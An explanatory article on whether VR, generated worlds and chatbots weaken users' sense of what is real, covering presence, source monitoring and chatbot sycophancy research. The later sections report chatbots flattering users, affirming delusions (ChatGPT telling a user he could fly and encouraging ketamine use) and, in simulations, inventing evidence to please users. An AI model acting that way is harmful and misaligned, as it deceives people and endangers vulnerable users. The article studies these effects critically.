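# Can AI-generated environments erode users' sense of what is real?

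## The technologies and the ways a sense of reality can fail

AI-generated environments are the places, conversations and media that an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces for a user, often while the user looks, types or speaks. Researchers disagree about whether spending time in them makes people worse at telling what is real. Such a decline would be a form of epistemic harm, which is damage to a person's ability to form true beliefs or to know where their beliefs came from.

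The question predates AI-generated environments. Social scientists began studying virtual reality seriously in the early 1990s, when trying it usually meant visiting a laboratory. Affordable headsets went on sale around 2015. Chatbots followed, and some people now talk to them for hours a day. Since 2025 the press has used the phrase "AI psychosis" for cases in which a user's break with reality accompanied heavy chatbot use. In January 2026 Google gave paying subscribers in the United States access to a system that turns a written sentence into a virtual place they can move through (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, *Project Genie*, 2026).

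### What the products do in late 2026

A virtual reality (VR) headset holds a small screen in front of each eye and redraws the images whenever the head moves, so a user can lean round a virtual table and see what is behind it. In *Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality*, Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues (2025) put the number of headsets in use worldwide at over 25 million, but add that most owners seldom use them after the purchase, which limits how much harm headsets could be doing to the public. Headsets can also reproduce real places. Owners of Meta's Quest headsets can scan a room and walk through it as a virtual world after Meta's servers process the scan, which takes up to eight hours.

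Chatbots answer typed or spoken messages in ordinary language and do not surround the user's senses. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can carry details about a user from one conversation to the next. An AI companion is a chatbot used or sold as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies build products for this purpose. Replika gives each user a continuing relationship with a companion that has a name and a face, and Character.AI offers characters that other users have written. A general-purpose chatbot also becomes a companion when somebody confides in it every night.

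AI-made media include still pictures, video and, most recently, generated worlds. An AI model produces a generated world from a prompt, and the user can move through it. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's current system on 27 October, and *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced its release to eligible subscribers three weeks later. The user starts with a description or an image and then changes the world while exploring it, for example by asking for rain or another character. According to the product page, also titled *Genie 4* (Google DeepMind), the worlds have sound and their characters can speak directly with the user. Several of the company's sample prompts specify footage with no trace of computer graphics.

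Google DeepMind acknowledges that Genie 4 supports only about a minute of continuous interaction, that details drift as the user moves around, and that real locations are not perfectly accurate. The last limit may matter more than it seems to, because heise online reported in May 2026, in *Like 2021 with LLMs*, that Google was extending its world generator to places from Street View. A person might later misremember a nearly correct copy of a street they know. Google DeepMind puts a watermark in everything Genie 4 produces, which helps software identify the output, but users can't perceive it.

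World Labs, a competitor, takes a different approach. Its *Marble* (2025) describes a system, also called Marble, that builds lasting 3D worlds from text, pictures, video or rough layouts. According to the company's *FAQ*, users can open these worlds directly in a VR headset but must export them to other software to add characters. World Labs has since released *Frameboy* (2026), a demonstration in which users explore a scene made from a single image, live in a web browser, at up to 15 frames a second. Headsets, talking characters and generated places are converging, but neither Genie 4 nor Marble alone yet supplies an inhabited world in which somebody could spend an afternoon.

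### Four different failures

Phrases like "losing touch with reality" cover at least four problems. A person can have any one of them without the others, and researchers measure each differently, so evidence about one is often little help in judging the others.

Derealization is the feeling that the outside world is unreal or dreamlike, though the person usually knows that it is real. Someone leaving an airport after a sleepless night may find that the street looks flat, like a film set, without doubting that it is a street. Depersonalization, which often accompanies derealization, is the feeling of being detached from one's own body, thoughts or self. Both can pass quickly. In the persistent syndrome, as Dokic (2024) explains in *The Feelings of Presence*, the world a person perceives does not feel present to them. Only the person affected can observe the feeling, so researchers rely on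 questionnaires such as the Cambridge Depersonalization Scale, which ask how often such experiences occur and how long they last. The obvious design for VR research is to give the questionnaire before and after a session.

Source confusion is a memory error in which a person remembers something correctly but attributes it to the wrong origin, such as reality instead of virtual reality. For example, a woman might tell her family that her doctor advised less salt when the advice came from an advertisement. Reality monitoring, the process by which the mind decides whether an experience or memory came from the world or from imagination, should catch some of these errors. It apparently relies partly on how vivid and detailed the experience or memory is. To test it, experimenters have participants see or do some things in reality and others in VR or in imagination. Later they give them a list that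 mixes those items with new ones, and ask whether each item is familiar and where it came from. The two questions must be separate because a participant who has forgotten an item has not confused its source.

Taking a fake for the real thing needs no fault of memory at all. A man watches an AI-made clip of his sister's street under water, believes it, and sends it to her. She replies that the street is dry, and he drops the belief. His judgment worked normally on bad evidence. Researchers study this with detection tasks, in which participants sort a mixture of genuine and artificial items. The raw share of fakes caught can mislead, so analysts often calculate a measure of sensitivity, d′:

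d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of fakes that the participant calls fake, F is the share of genuine items that the participant calls fake, and z converts each share into a position on the standard normal curve. Someone who flags 80% of the fakes and 20% of the genuine items scores about 1.7. Someone who flags 80% of each scores zero, because they catch just as many fakes but also reject most genuine items, which is another way of failing to tell what is real.

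A delusion is a fixed false belief that persists despite contrary evidence. For example, a man may be certain that a newsreader sends him private messages and treat the station's denial as further proof. Delusions can occur alone or as part of psychosis, a state of lost contact with reality that can also include hallucinations and disordered thought. The standard assessment is an interview in which a clinician asks how sure the person is, what would change their mind, whether people around them share the belief, and how it has affected their sleep, work and relationships. A chat log contains only what the user typed, which may be fiction, a joke or a passing idea, so a researcher who has only logs can identify talk that resembles a delusion but cannot diagnose one.

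"AI psychosis" is also a popular label rather than a diagnosis. People use it for psychosis or delusions linked to chatbot use, whether or not the chatbot caused them. Chatbots might contribute through sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. In a delusional spiral, a user's confidence in a false belief grows over a long exchange as the chatbot affirms it. A spiral doesn't always end in a clinical delusion, since some users give up the belief once a friend or another source contradicts it.

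One of the four failures can still lead to another. Someone briefly fooled by a clip may remember it a year later as something they saw on the evening news, and a person whose surroundings have felt unreal for weeks may adopt a strange explanation for the feeling. But each of these links needs its own evidence.

### Feeling present and believing

Two terms from VR research, immersion and presence, cause much of the confusion. Immersion is how fully the equipment surrounds the user's senses and responds to movement. Presence is the user's feeling of being in the virtual place while knowing it is virtual. More immersive equipment tends to produce more presence, but the scene and the user matter too. In Pyae's *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), 24 people built Marble worlds and explored them with a mouse and keyboard. They felt presence in brief moments, and it did not build up.

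*A Separate Reality* (Slater et al., 2022) divides presence into two illusions. Place illusion is the sense of being there. It arises because the view changes as the user turns, bends or looks round a corner, much as it would outside the headset. Plausibility is the sense that the events are actually happening. It depends on whether the scene responds to the user and fits what the user expects, and a small detail can break it. Some participants in a simulated bar fight over football objected that football fans would never drink in a bar with that decoration. Yet people in a program for treating fear of heights accepted a whale swimming between the buildings without comment.

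Both terms apply only when the user knows the experience is an illusion. Slater and colleagues give the example of a heavy virtual cube that hangs in the air and suddenly drops. Most users would jump back to protect their toes, even though they know there is no cube. Hartmann and Hofer (2022), in *I Know It Is Not Real (And That Matters)*, explain this by treating presence as an automatic feeling, driven mostly by the senses, that runs in parallel with the awareness of using a medium. The bodily response can be strong. Schöne, Kisker and colleagues (2023), in *The reality of virtual reality*, raised one group of volunteers 33 metres in a fire truck's basket and showed another group the same ride in a headset. Most measures of brain activity and heart rhythm barely differed between the groups. Stress in a headset is therefore poor evidence of what the wearer believes.

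Presence questionnaires also do not show whether users mistake a virtual environment for reality. Their questions cover, for instance, how strongly participants felt they were "there", or whether they remember the virtual world as somewhere they saw or somewhere they visited. Weber, Weibel and Mast want researchers to measure perceived realism as well, but people can find a scene realistic without thinking it is real. Schöne and colleagues point out that presence scores are meant for comparing virtual environments with each other, not with reality.

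Derealization is close to the reverse of presence, the feeling headset users have of being in a real place even though they don't believe they are. People experiencing derealization still believe their surroundings are real, but the surroundings don't feel real to them. If the feeling and the belief can each occur without the other, a technology could disturb one and leave the other unaffected.

The definition of presence includes the user's knowledge that the place is virtual, but a definition cannot guarantee that every user keeps that knowledge in mind or recalls it a month later. Users who know that a place is virtual can still misjudge what happens in it. Slater and colleagues describe a pilot study of a virtual rock concert in which about half of the 20 participants perceived troubling behaviour in the crowd, such as people staring at them, that nobody had programmed.

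*Presence Is Reality* (2026) goes further and rejects the sharp division between presence and the sense of reality. It argues that the two are continuous and that similar processes produce both, citing work on the senses and the body along with preliminary brain imaging. *The Reality Illusion*, a plain-language companion essay by the same authors, grants the common-sense reply that users know a scene is virtual because they remember putting on the headset or because the picture suddenly looks worse, but it treats the distinction as an illusion. Shared processes would not show that users end up with false beliefs. Still, users cannot always rely on these cues, because better screens will remove the drop in picture quality, and video clips and chat windows don't involve a headset.

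### Where the three views part

Some people argue that realistic media weaken everyone's sense of what is real. The more closely an artificial experience resembles an ordinary one, they say, the fewer cues the mind has for telling them apart, even in a healthy brain. Others argue that agreeable chatbots can mislead people of sound mind. In their view, vividness hardly matters, because a reasonable person may come to believe a false idea after a sycophantic chatbot affirms it in plain text for weeks. Those who think the danger is small, or limited to vulnerable people, reply that nearly all users keep track of what is artificial, and that most who lose track were already ill or close to it.

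More than one of these views could be true. For example, headsets could leave healthy users with a few source errors, while chatbots seriously harm only people prone to psychosis. The main disagreements are over who is at risk, whether knowing that something is artificial protects a person, and whether the effects outlast the session. For chatbots, the direction of cause is also disputed. A person who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness, and the log could look much the same as if the chatbot had triggered the psychosis.

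## The view that realistic media weaken everyone's sense of what is real

This view starts from ordinary memory, which contains no reliable mark of where an experience came from, so it does not need to assume that anybody is ill. One founder of the research recalls, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column*, wondering what keeps a memory that constructs the past from fabricating it. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out the framework that researchers still use to answer that question, in which people work out where a memory came from and can get it wrong.

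The clues are features of the memory itself. *Monitoring what is real* lists the place and time, sensory qualities such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of mental effort such as reasoning. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably decide that they heard it on the radio. Memories of real events tend to have more sensory detail and context, and memories of imagined events more traces of mental effort. These differences are only averages, so the clues can mislead. A man who remembers the stiffness of the key will conclude that he locked the back door, but he could easily be imagining it because he has turned that key a thousand times.

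People also judge where a memory came from by what is plausible. According to *Source memory for advertisements*, somebody may decide that they read a statement in a left-wing newspaper because it sounds left-wing. This shortcut works only when the world follows its usual patterns. Other memories can interfere too. Henkel and Franklin, in *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, found that people more often claimed to have seen an object they had only imagined if it resembled something they had seen. Errors increased with the number of similar objects they had seen.

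### A threshold for reality

A similar problem arises while an experience is still going on. Seeing a thing and imagining it activate much of the same brain machinery, so the brain needs some way to tell which it is doing. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, propose a very simple one. The brain adds the imagined and the perceived signals together and checks whether the total is strong enough:

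P = V + αX, and the experience counts as real if P > T

Here V is the strength of the imagined signal, X is the strength of the signal from the eyes, α is a weight, and T is the reality threshold. The sum does not show how much each source contributed.

To test this, they had each participant try ten times to imagine a pattern of tilted stripes while watching flickering noise on a screen. On the tenth attempt, a faint real pattern gradually appeared without warning. It had the same tilt as the imagined pattern for some participants and was perpendicular to it for others. Participants rated how vivid their imagery had been and then said whether a real pattern had been on the screen. Each person could do this final trial only once, because anyone who learns that real patterns may appear will start looking for them.

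Among the 272 people in the analysis, 41% of those imagining the matching pattern said that it was real, against 25% of those imagining the other one. "Real" was the correct answer in both groups. The two figures should have been about equal if the brain kept imagination and perception apart, and the matching group's figure should have been lower if the brain discounted whatever matched the person's intention to imagine. The second possibility comes from a 1910 experiment in which Mary Cheves West Perky secretly projected faint pictures of the objects her participants were imagining, and all of them took the pictures for their own imagination. Dijkstra and Fleming found the opposite, and in their matching group, people who judged the pattern real also rated their imagery as more vivid, at 3.1 against 2.2 on a five-point scale, as though some of what they saw had been added to what they imagined.

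A second experiment, with 339 participants, never showed a pattern, so nobody could rate a real one by mistake, as those people in the first experiment might have. About 40 people, or 12%, still reported that the pattern they had been imagining was really there. Their imagery was more vivid than other people's, both on that trial and on the earlier ones. Brain scans of 35 people from another study gave weaker support. Activity in the same three brain areas tracked the vividness of imagery and the visibility of real pictures, but a program trained to recognise one from brain activity could recognise the other only 52 or 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

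A worked example shows what the model implies. Suppose that signal strength varies from moment to moment along a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold is 2. The chance that a mental image of average strength μ passes as real is then

1 − Φ(2 − μ)

where Φ gives the share of the standard normal curve below a value. An image of average strength 1 passes about 16% of the time. Increase its strength to 1.5 and it passes about 31% of the time, nearly twice as often. At 2 it passes half the time.

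Raising the threshold would help, but the brain would also dismiss more real sights. Suppose that real sights have an average strength of 3.5. With the threshold at 2, the brain wrongly dismisses about 7% of them. With the threshold at 2.5, the stronger image goes back to passing 16% of the time, but the brain now dismisses 16% of real sights as well. Because the two kinds of signal are closer together, no threshold can separate them as well as before.

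These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such strengths in daily life. Dijkstra and Fleming's simulations were also meant to predict the direction of the effects rather than their size. The simulations set the threshold at the average vividness of imagery, so about half of all mental images would pass it when the screen was empty. Only 12% of people reported seeing an image on an empty screen.

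### How far people notice the error

Before the 2023 results, *Mistaking imagination for reality* (Dijkstra, Mazor and colleagues, 2021) reported three experiments in which people tried to detect real patterns that they knew might appear. In the first, with 96 participants, imagining the pattern raised correct detections by 6 percentage points and false reports by 11. In the third, with 36 participants, imagining a different pattern did not produce the same general leaning towards "yes", but false reports rose by about 5 points whichever pattern people imagined. Distraction would explain that rise as well as confusing imagination with reality would. The paper also cannot rule out that some participants gave the answers they thought the experimenters wanted. In the second experiment, people who suspected that imagining had influenced them showed the larger effect. They may have noticed a real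 influence, or expected one and answered accordingly.

These errors would matter less if people could sense when they were making them. Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024), in *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, asked participants to rate their confidence after every answer. Someone who knows that imagining stripes makes them see stripes should trust a "yes" less while imagining. Participants showed no such caution in either of two experiments, with 102 and 111 people. In a statistical model, the point at which they felt confident had moved along with the point at which they said "yes". Simpler tests of the ratings gave less consistent results. Confidence did not reliably change in the first experiment, but in the second, people were slightly more confident in their "yes" answers when they had been imagining the same pattern.

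Yet after the second experiment, the same people answered fairly well when asked how imagining the matching pattern had generally affected their reports. Their average answer was 68, on a scale where 50 meant no effect and 100 meant that it made them more likely to report a pattern. But how strongly they believed they had been influenced was unrelated to how much they had been, or to their confidence on individual trials. Someone can know that they are prone to a mistake and still not recognise it when they make it. Advocates of the first view can fairly use this against the reassurance that everybody knows headsets and AI-made videos are artificial.

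### The argument from vanishing cues

These findings suggest an argument about how technology could weaken people's sense of what is real. People can't directly perceive where an experience or memory came from, so they judge mainly by how strong and detailed it is. This works because imagined things have usually been fainter and less detailed than real ones. Headsets, AI-made video and generated worlds provide detail without the real event, and each new version provides more. As the difference shrinks, even people with healthy brains should make more mistakes, because their brains still follow a rule that used to work.

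Research on memory gives this view some support. *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes that people find it harder to remember where something came from when the possible sources are similar. Dijkstra and Fleming themselves conclude that if VR or brain stimulation drives sensory signals in the near future, people may be less able to tell reality from unreality than they would like to believe.

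Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, offers a mathematical version. He borrows from a method of training AI in which one network, the generator, makes fake data and another, the discriminator, tries to tell the fakes from real examples. Gershman suggests that the brain contains something similar, and that an experience feels real when the brain's discriminator accepts it. If G is the probability that the generator would produce a given item and P is the probability that the world would, the best possible discriminator gives the answer

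D = G / (G + P)

When the generator copies the world perfectly, G equals P for every item and D is always one half, so even an ideal judge can only guess. But Gershman's generator is part of the brain, not a commercial product, and he calls his discussion of psychology "rampantly speculative". His formula also covers only the information in the item itself. A judge who had only a perfect fake photograph of a flooded street could not tell that it was fake, but a judge who could also phone somebody living there could find out.

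### Warnings about long immersion

Before most of these experiments, Madary and Metzinger (2016) suggested in *Real Virtuality*, a proposed code of conduct for VR, that long immersion could damage the mechanisms that make the world and one's own body feel real. They argue that VR works by manipulating the same mechanisms that go wrong in depersonalization and derealization, or very similar ones. Heavy users might come to feel at home only in the virtual world and experience their real surroundings, and even their bodies, as unreal. They might also lose some of their sense of controlling their own movements, because in a headset that sense always depends on the equipment.

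This is a prediction about feelings. Madary and Metzinger say that VR users do not believe the virtual environment is real, and that people with the disorder do not form false beliefs about reality either. So even if the prediction is right, heavy users would not necessarily become easier to fool. Madary and Metzinger acknowledge in a footnote that the causal link is speculation, and they ask for long-term studies.

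One technology that might affect belief directly is "substitutional reality", in which a headset switches between a live panoramic view of a room and an earlier recording of it. Users may lose track of which they are watching. Both appear on the same screen, so the recording needs no better picture quality than the live view, and knowing that they are wearing a headset doesn't help users tell the two apart.

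Mel Slater, whose division of presence into two illusions has shaped much VR research, published a broader set of warnings with colleagues in 2020. Slater (2021) returns to several of them in *Beyond Speculation About the Ethics of Virtual Reality*. People might feel let down when they leave an exciting virtual world, and some might come to prioritize it over the real one. Realistic fakes might also give people first-hand experiences that appear to confirm a conspiracy theory, such as a private conversation in which a well-known politician admits to it. Societies already divided over text and video could then also become divided over what people feel they have experienced.

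Slater calls these articles, including his own from 2020 and Madary and Metzinger's, "wholly speculative". The anecdotes also conflict. Some viewers of the film *Avatar* were distressed at losing the beauty of Pandora, its fictional setting, and many participants in one of Slater's studies, who had spent time together on a virtual island on six days, were sorry when the study ended. But the VR pioneer Jaron Lanier reported that early users were delighted by how vivid the physical world looked when they took off their headsets. Slater proposes a safe test based on that reaction, in which researchers would put people in a dull, empty virtual world for a long time and see whether reality seemed richer afterwards. He adds that reading a book can also change how people see reality, so a change alone would not prove harm.

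### Whether the argument reaches virtual reality

The argument faces a difficulty because the threshold model is about telling imagination from perception, and a virtual table is not imagined. Light from a real screen enters the user's eyes, and the brain is right to treat the signal as coming from outside. The user might still mistake the table for a solid object and lean on it, but Dijkstra and Fleming's experiments did not test anything like that mistake. Their participants judged faint stripes close to the limit of what people can see, whereas a headset shows bright, clear images that pass any plausible threshold at once. If passing the threshold were enough to make people believe a table was physical, headset users would already be trying to set objects down on virtual tables.

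In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) ask why people need to distinguish what they imagine from what they perceive. People imagine things to find out what would happen. Someone buying a couch, for example, can picture turning it on its side to see whether it will fit through the front door. The simulation is useful only if it draws on what the brain has learned from seeing and moving real objects. A second perceptual system just for imagining would be wasteful, so the brain reuses the one it has. It therefore needs a way to tell the imagined couch from a real one.

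The 2026 paper considers two cues that could prevent this, richness of detail and deliberate control, and finds that neither is conclusive. Imagination usually leaves details out, but not always. People usually control what they imagine, but some images come to mind involuntarily, and people also exert control over perception whenever they pay attention to something. The brain probably has to weigh both cues and adjust to the task. In a headset, however, both cues indicate perception, because the scene is richly detailed and the user can't change it just by wanting to. The user is correct to conclude "I am perceiving this", and an ability that evolved to distinguish imagination from perception may be of no further help.

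An experience can also feel real to people who know that it isn't. Dijkstra and colleagues give the example of Charles Bonnet syndrome, in which people with failing sight have visual hallucinations and generally know that these are not real. Lucid dreamers know that they are dreaming while the dream still feels real. Headset users seem to be in a similar position. Their knowledge comes from outside the picture, because they remember putting the device on and know that they live in a flat in Leeds, not on a space station.

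That knowledge is weakest in memory, where the source monitoring framework supports the first view better than the threshold model does. The framework covers confusion between two outside sources, such as radio and television or a headset and a room, as well as confusion involving imagination. A virtual visit to a café should leave memories of colours, a layout and turning round to look at the counter, with little trace of the effort of imagining. By the framework's criteria, that looks like the memory of a real visit. A whale swimming past the window would reveal that the visit was virtual, but an ordinary café would not. The person would then have to rely on remembering the headset, and if that memory fades before the memory of the café does, a healthy person could mistake the virtual visit for a real one.

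## The view that agreeable chatbots can mislead people of sound mind

Early in 2025 Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using ChatGPT for everyday office tasks. He had no history of mental illness, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times that June. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) adds that he took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family. According to eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink*, ChatGPT's tone changed once he raised simulation theory, the idea that reality is an illusion controlled by an outside intelligence. It called him one of "the Breakers", souls sent into false systems to wake them from within, and answered yes when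 he asked whether he could fly if he thought hard enough.

A newspaper story can't establish what caused Torres's beliefs. The same day, the technology blogger Gruber (2025) objected that Hill had plenty of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. Torres was apparently already taking ketamine, which can make the world feel unreal on its own. Clinical cases can have similar complications. The patient in *You're Not Crazy*, a report of new-onset psychosis in a ChatGPT user, was taking an antidepressant and a stimulant. Anyone who argues that chatbots can mislead healthy people therefore needs to explain how this happens as well as cite cases.

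Torres was reading text, so vivid imagery can't be the mechanism, and he knew that software had produced it. A headset user who knows that a table is virtual won't lean on it, but knowing that a chatbot is artificial doesn't tell a user whether its claims are true. Unlike a film, a chatbot can also answer a user's particular doubts. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) contrasts chatbots, which write new material on demand, with search engines, which can return a slanted selection but only of existing material.

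### How training on approval produces agreement

Developers train a chatbot in two phases. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. In the second phase, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people score or compare the model's answers. Developers use these judgments to build a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will like, and then train the chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

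Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that ordinary human biases enter the model through the scores raters give its answers. People favour information that supports their beliefs and reasoning that leads to comforting conclusions. Validation feels good to raters whether or not it is accurate or good for the user in the long run. The developers wanted helpful answers, but they trained the model on approval, which is only a rough substitute for helpfulness.

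Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In an idealized version of the training, the probability of each possible answer changes according to

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward and β is how hard the training pushes. Suppose that a model initially agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time, and that agreeing answers all score one point higher. With β at 1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of about 2.7, and the model now agrees 54% of the time. With β at 2, it agrees 76% of the time. But if it had agreed only 1% of the time to begin with, the weaker training would raise that to just under 3%. A model that is sure of its facts gives the training little agreement to amplify.

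Shapira and his co-authors tested whether real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added pressure from the user, such as a wrong answer offered tentatively. For each question they generated 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The answers that agreed scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers had a model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Training on approval therefore does not make every answer sycophantic, and it favoured the truth on most of these questions.

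Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. The second reason would matter most when raters grade answers to their own questions, since they would usually hold any misconceptions those questions contain. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models, but they have not tested this. Users may also reward sycophancy by coming back. In experiments by Rathje and colleagues that Batista and Griffiths summarize, people rated sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. The resulting flattery can be extravagant. In the conversations examined in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages.

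### A delusion for two

Psychiatrists use the term *folie à deux* for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. Dohnány and colleagues think something similar can happen between a person and a chatbot, although they don't claim that the chatbot believes anything. A user mentions a suspicion, the chatbot affirms it, and the user becomes more certain and states it more strongly. Because each reply depends on the conversation so far, the stronger wording makes the next reply more likely to go further, and the cycle repeats.

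Attachment to a chatbot can speed this up. Users tend to underestimate how much chatbots flatter them, and someone who regards the chatbot as a friend may be slower to question it. If they also see less of other people, they are less likely to hear objections. The user ends up hearing a stronger version of their own interpretation of events, which sounds like an independent opinion.

To test the idea, Dohnány's team ran 300 short conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played the user and another played the chatbot. Each began with the user wondering whether colleagues had deliberately left them out of lunch. The researchers varied how paranoid the user was at the start and gave the chatbot one of six manners, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated the paranoia in every message from 1 to 10. More paranoia in either side's message predicted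 more in the other's next message.

The simulation involved no people, so it shows that two language models can intensify each other's responses but provides little evidence about human minds. Real chat logs offer some support. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) found that a statistical model in which user and chatbot influence each other fitted the logs of 19 users better than one in which the chatbot does not influence the user. But all 19 had already shown delusional thinking. Dohnány and colleagues expect the greatest risk among people vulnerable to mental illness and only subtler effects in everyone else, and they call many parts of their account speculative.

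### Three confirmations

Their account relies on human biases as well as the chatbot's. A stronger claim is that the loop could mislead even somebody who reasons perfectly, and a small calculation shows why. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, can be written as

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false.

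Suppose that an amateur inventor thinks there is a 10% chance that his battery design beats anything on the market. His odds are 1 to 9. He asks a chatbot, which gives him three points in the design's favour. He judges each to be twice as likely to turn up if the design is good, and he treats them as independent:

1/9 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8/9, a probability of about 47%

The user's arithmetic is right, but he has misjudged how the chatbot chose its points. If it looked only for points in his favour, and would have found three for a bad design too, each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and his confidence in the design should still be 10%. If he kept making the same mistake, ten such points would leave him 99% sure.

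A more cautious inventor might assume that half of the chatbot's replies are automatic agreement. If an honest reply would support a good design two times in three and a bad one once in three, each favourable reply has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. Three favourable replies raise his confidence that the design is good to only 18%, but ten still raise it to 51%. He can protect himself further only by noticing that ten favourable replies in a row suggest the chatbot automatically agrees more than half the time.

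### A perfect reasoner meets a flatterer

Chandra and colleagues turn this into a model of a whole conversation. The user wants to know which of two claims is true, for example that vaccines are safe or that they are dangerous. She begins at 50% for each. In the simulations, "safe" is true. Every round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. She picks it at random according to her current belief, so someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so 70% of the time.
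2. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence, which might be the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. The bot picks its reply. With probability π, its rate of sycophancy, it reports whatever will most increase the user's confidence in the opinion she has just stated, and it may invent this. Otherwise it picks one of the two headlines at random and reports it accurately.
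4. The user applies Bayes' rule. In the first version she believes that the bot is always impartial, so she multiplies her odds by 1.5 in favour of whichever claim the reply supports.

The bot is built only to please the user in each round, and it isn't told which claim is true. Chandra's team counted a conversation as a catastrophic delusional spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim within 100 rounds. Each reply shifts the user's odds by a factor of 1.5, so reaching that threshold takes twelve more replies supporting the false claim than supporting the true one. The team ran 10,000 conversations at each of eleven rates of sycophancy.

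With an impartial bot, fewer than 1% of users should get that far, through bad luck with the headlines. In the simulations, the rate was significantly higher even when the bot was sycophantic only 10% of the time, and it reached 50% when the bot was always sycophantic. A bot that is always sycophantic conveys no information about vaccines, and users tend to become certain of whichever opinion they happen to state first. To separate the effect of sycophancy from that of falsehood, the researchers also tested a bot that made up claims at random. It misled fewer users than the sycophantic bot at every rate, because its claims did not depend on what the user had just said.

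Preventing the bot from making things up helped, but spirals still became more common as sycophancy rose, again starting at a rate of one tenth. This is because, under the settings used, when the user says that vaccines are dangerous, a truthful but sycophantic bot reports an alarming headline if at least one of two is alarming, which happens 64% of the time. An impartial bot would report an alarming headline 40% of the time. A user who has come to believe the falsehood can therefore keep receiving more true evidence for it than against it. By the same arithmetic, this happens once the bot is sycophantic in more than about 42% of its replies.

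### When the user knows

The other remedy is to warn people. In the next version, the user knows exactly how a sycophantic bot works but not how often this one is sycophantic, so she has to estimate that while also estimating whether vaccines are safe. Far fewer users spiralled, but when the bot was sycophantic between 10% and 50% of the time, spiralling was still significantly more common than with an impartial bot. Above 50% it became less common, because heavy flattery is easy to spot. When the two remedies were combined, a bot that told only the truth was more dangerous to a user who knew about sycophancy than one that invented things, probably because sycophancy is harder to detect when the bot only selects among true facts.

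Chandra and colleagues compare this with a known result in economics, that a prosecutor who strategically chooses what evidence to produce can raise the conviction rate even if the judge understands the strategy. But Bayes' rule limits the effect on informed users. Whatever the bot does, someone who starts at even odds and correctly understands how it works will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the rates of sycophancy she thought possible. Chandra and colleagues respond that even a low rate can affect many people, quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "0.1% of a billion users is still a million people".

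Real users may benefit less from a warning than the ideal user does. Torres came to suspect that ChatGPT was flattering him but kept talking to it. So did Allan Brooks, who had become convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who studied Brooks's conversation, told Fortune (2025) that he sympathized with anyone the model confused or misled. In other studies that Chandra's team cites, some people who noticed the flattery trusted the chatbot less, while others didn't mind it, including one who described the chatbot as manipulative, "just not in a bad way".

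### Do people take selected evidence at face value?

Much of the argument rests on users treating what a chatbot selects for them as a fair sample. Batista and Griffiths, who reached similar conclusions with their own Bayesian analysis, tested this by asking 557 people recruited online to discover the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6. Many people guess something like "increases by two", but the rule was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess, rated their confidence in it and saw another sequence from GPT-5.1. For some participants, the chatbot was instructed to give sequences that fit their guess (such as 8-10-12), and for others, sequences that broke it (such as 2-8-14). Another group got even numbers from a list drawn up in advance, and for one group the chatbot had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

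Only 5.9% of those using the default chatbot found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw the prepared list. Confidence rose by about 5 points out of 100 in the first group and fell by 57 in the second, where the sequences kept contradicting people's guesses. People did about as badly with the default chatbot as with the one instructed to confirm their guesses. A fifth group used a chatbot that praised their thinking enthusiastically but had no instructions about the numbers, and 11.8% of them found the rule. People were held back because they rarely saw a sequence that could prove them wrong, and praise doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle.

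This is the best evidence here that healthy people can be misled in the way the models describe, but the experiment was very different from Torres's case. The median participant spent five and a half minutes on a puzzle that had no personal meaning for them. A guess of "even numbers that increase by two" is too narrow, but it is not a break with reality. Dropout was also uneven, with 16.1% of those shown the prepared list giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose chatbot always confirmed.

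### What else the result depends on

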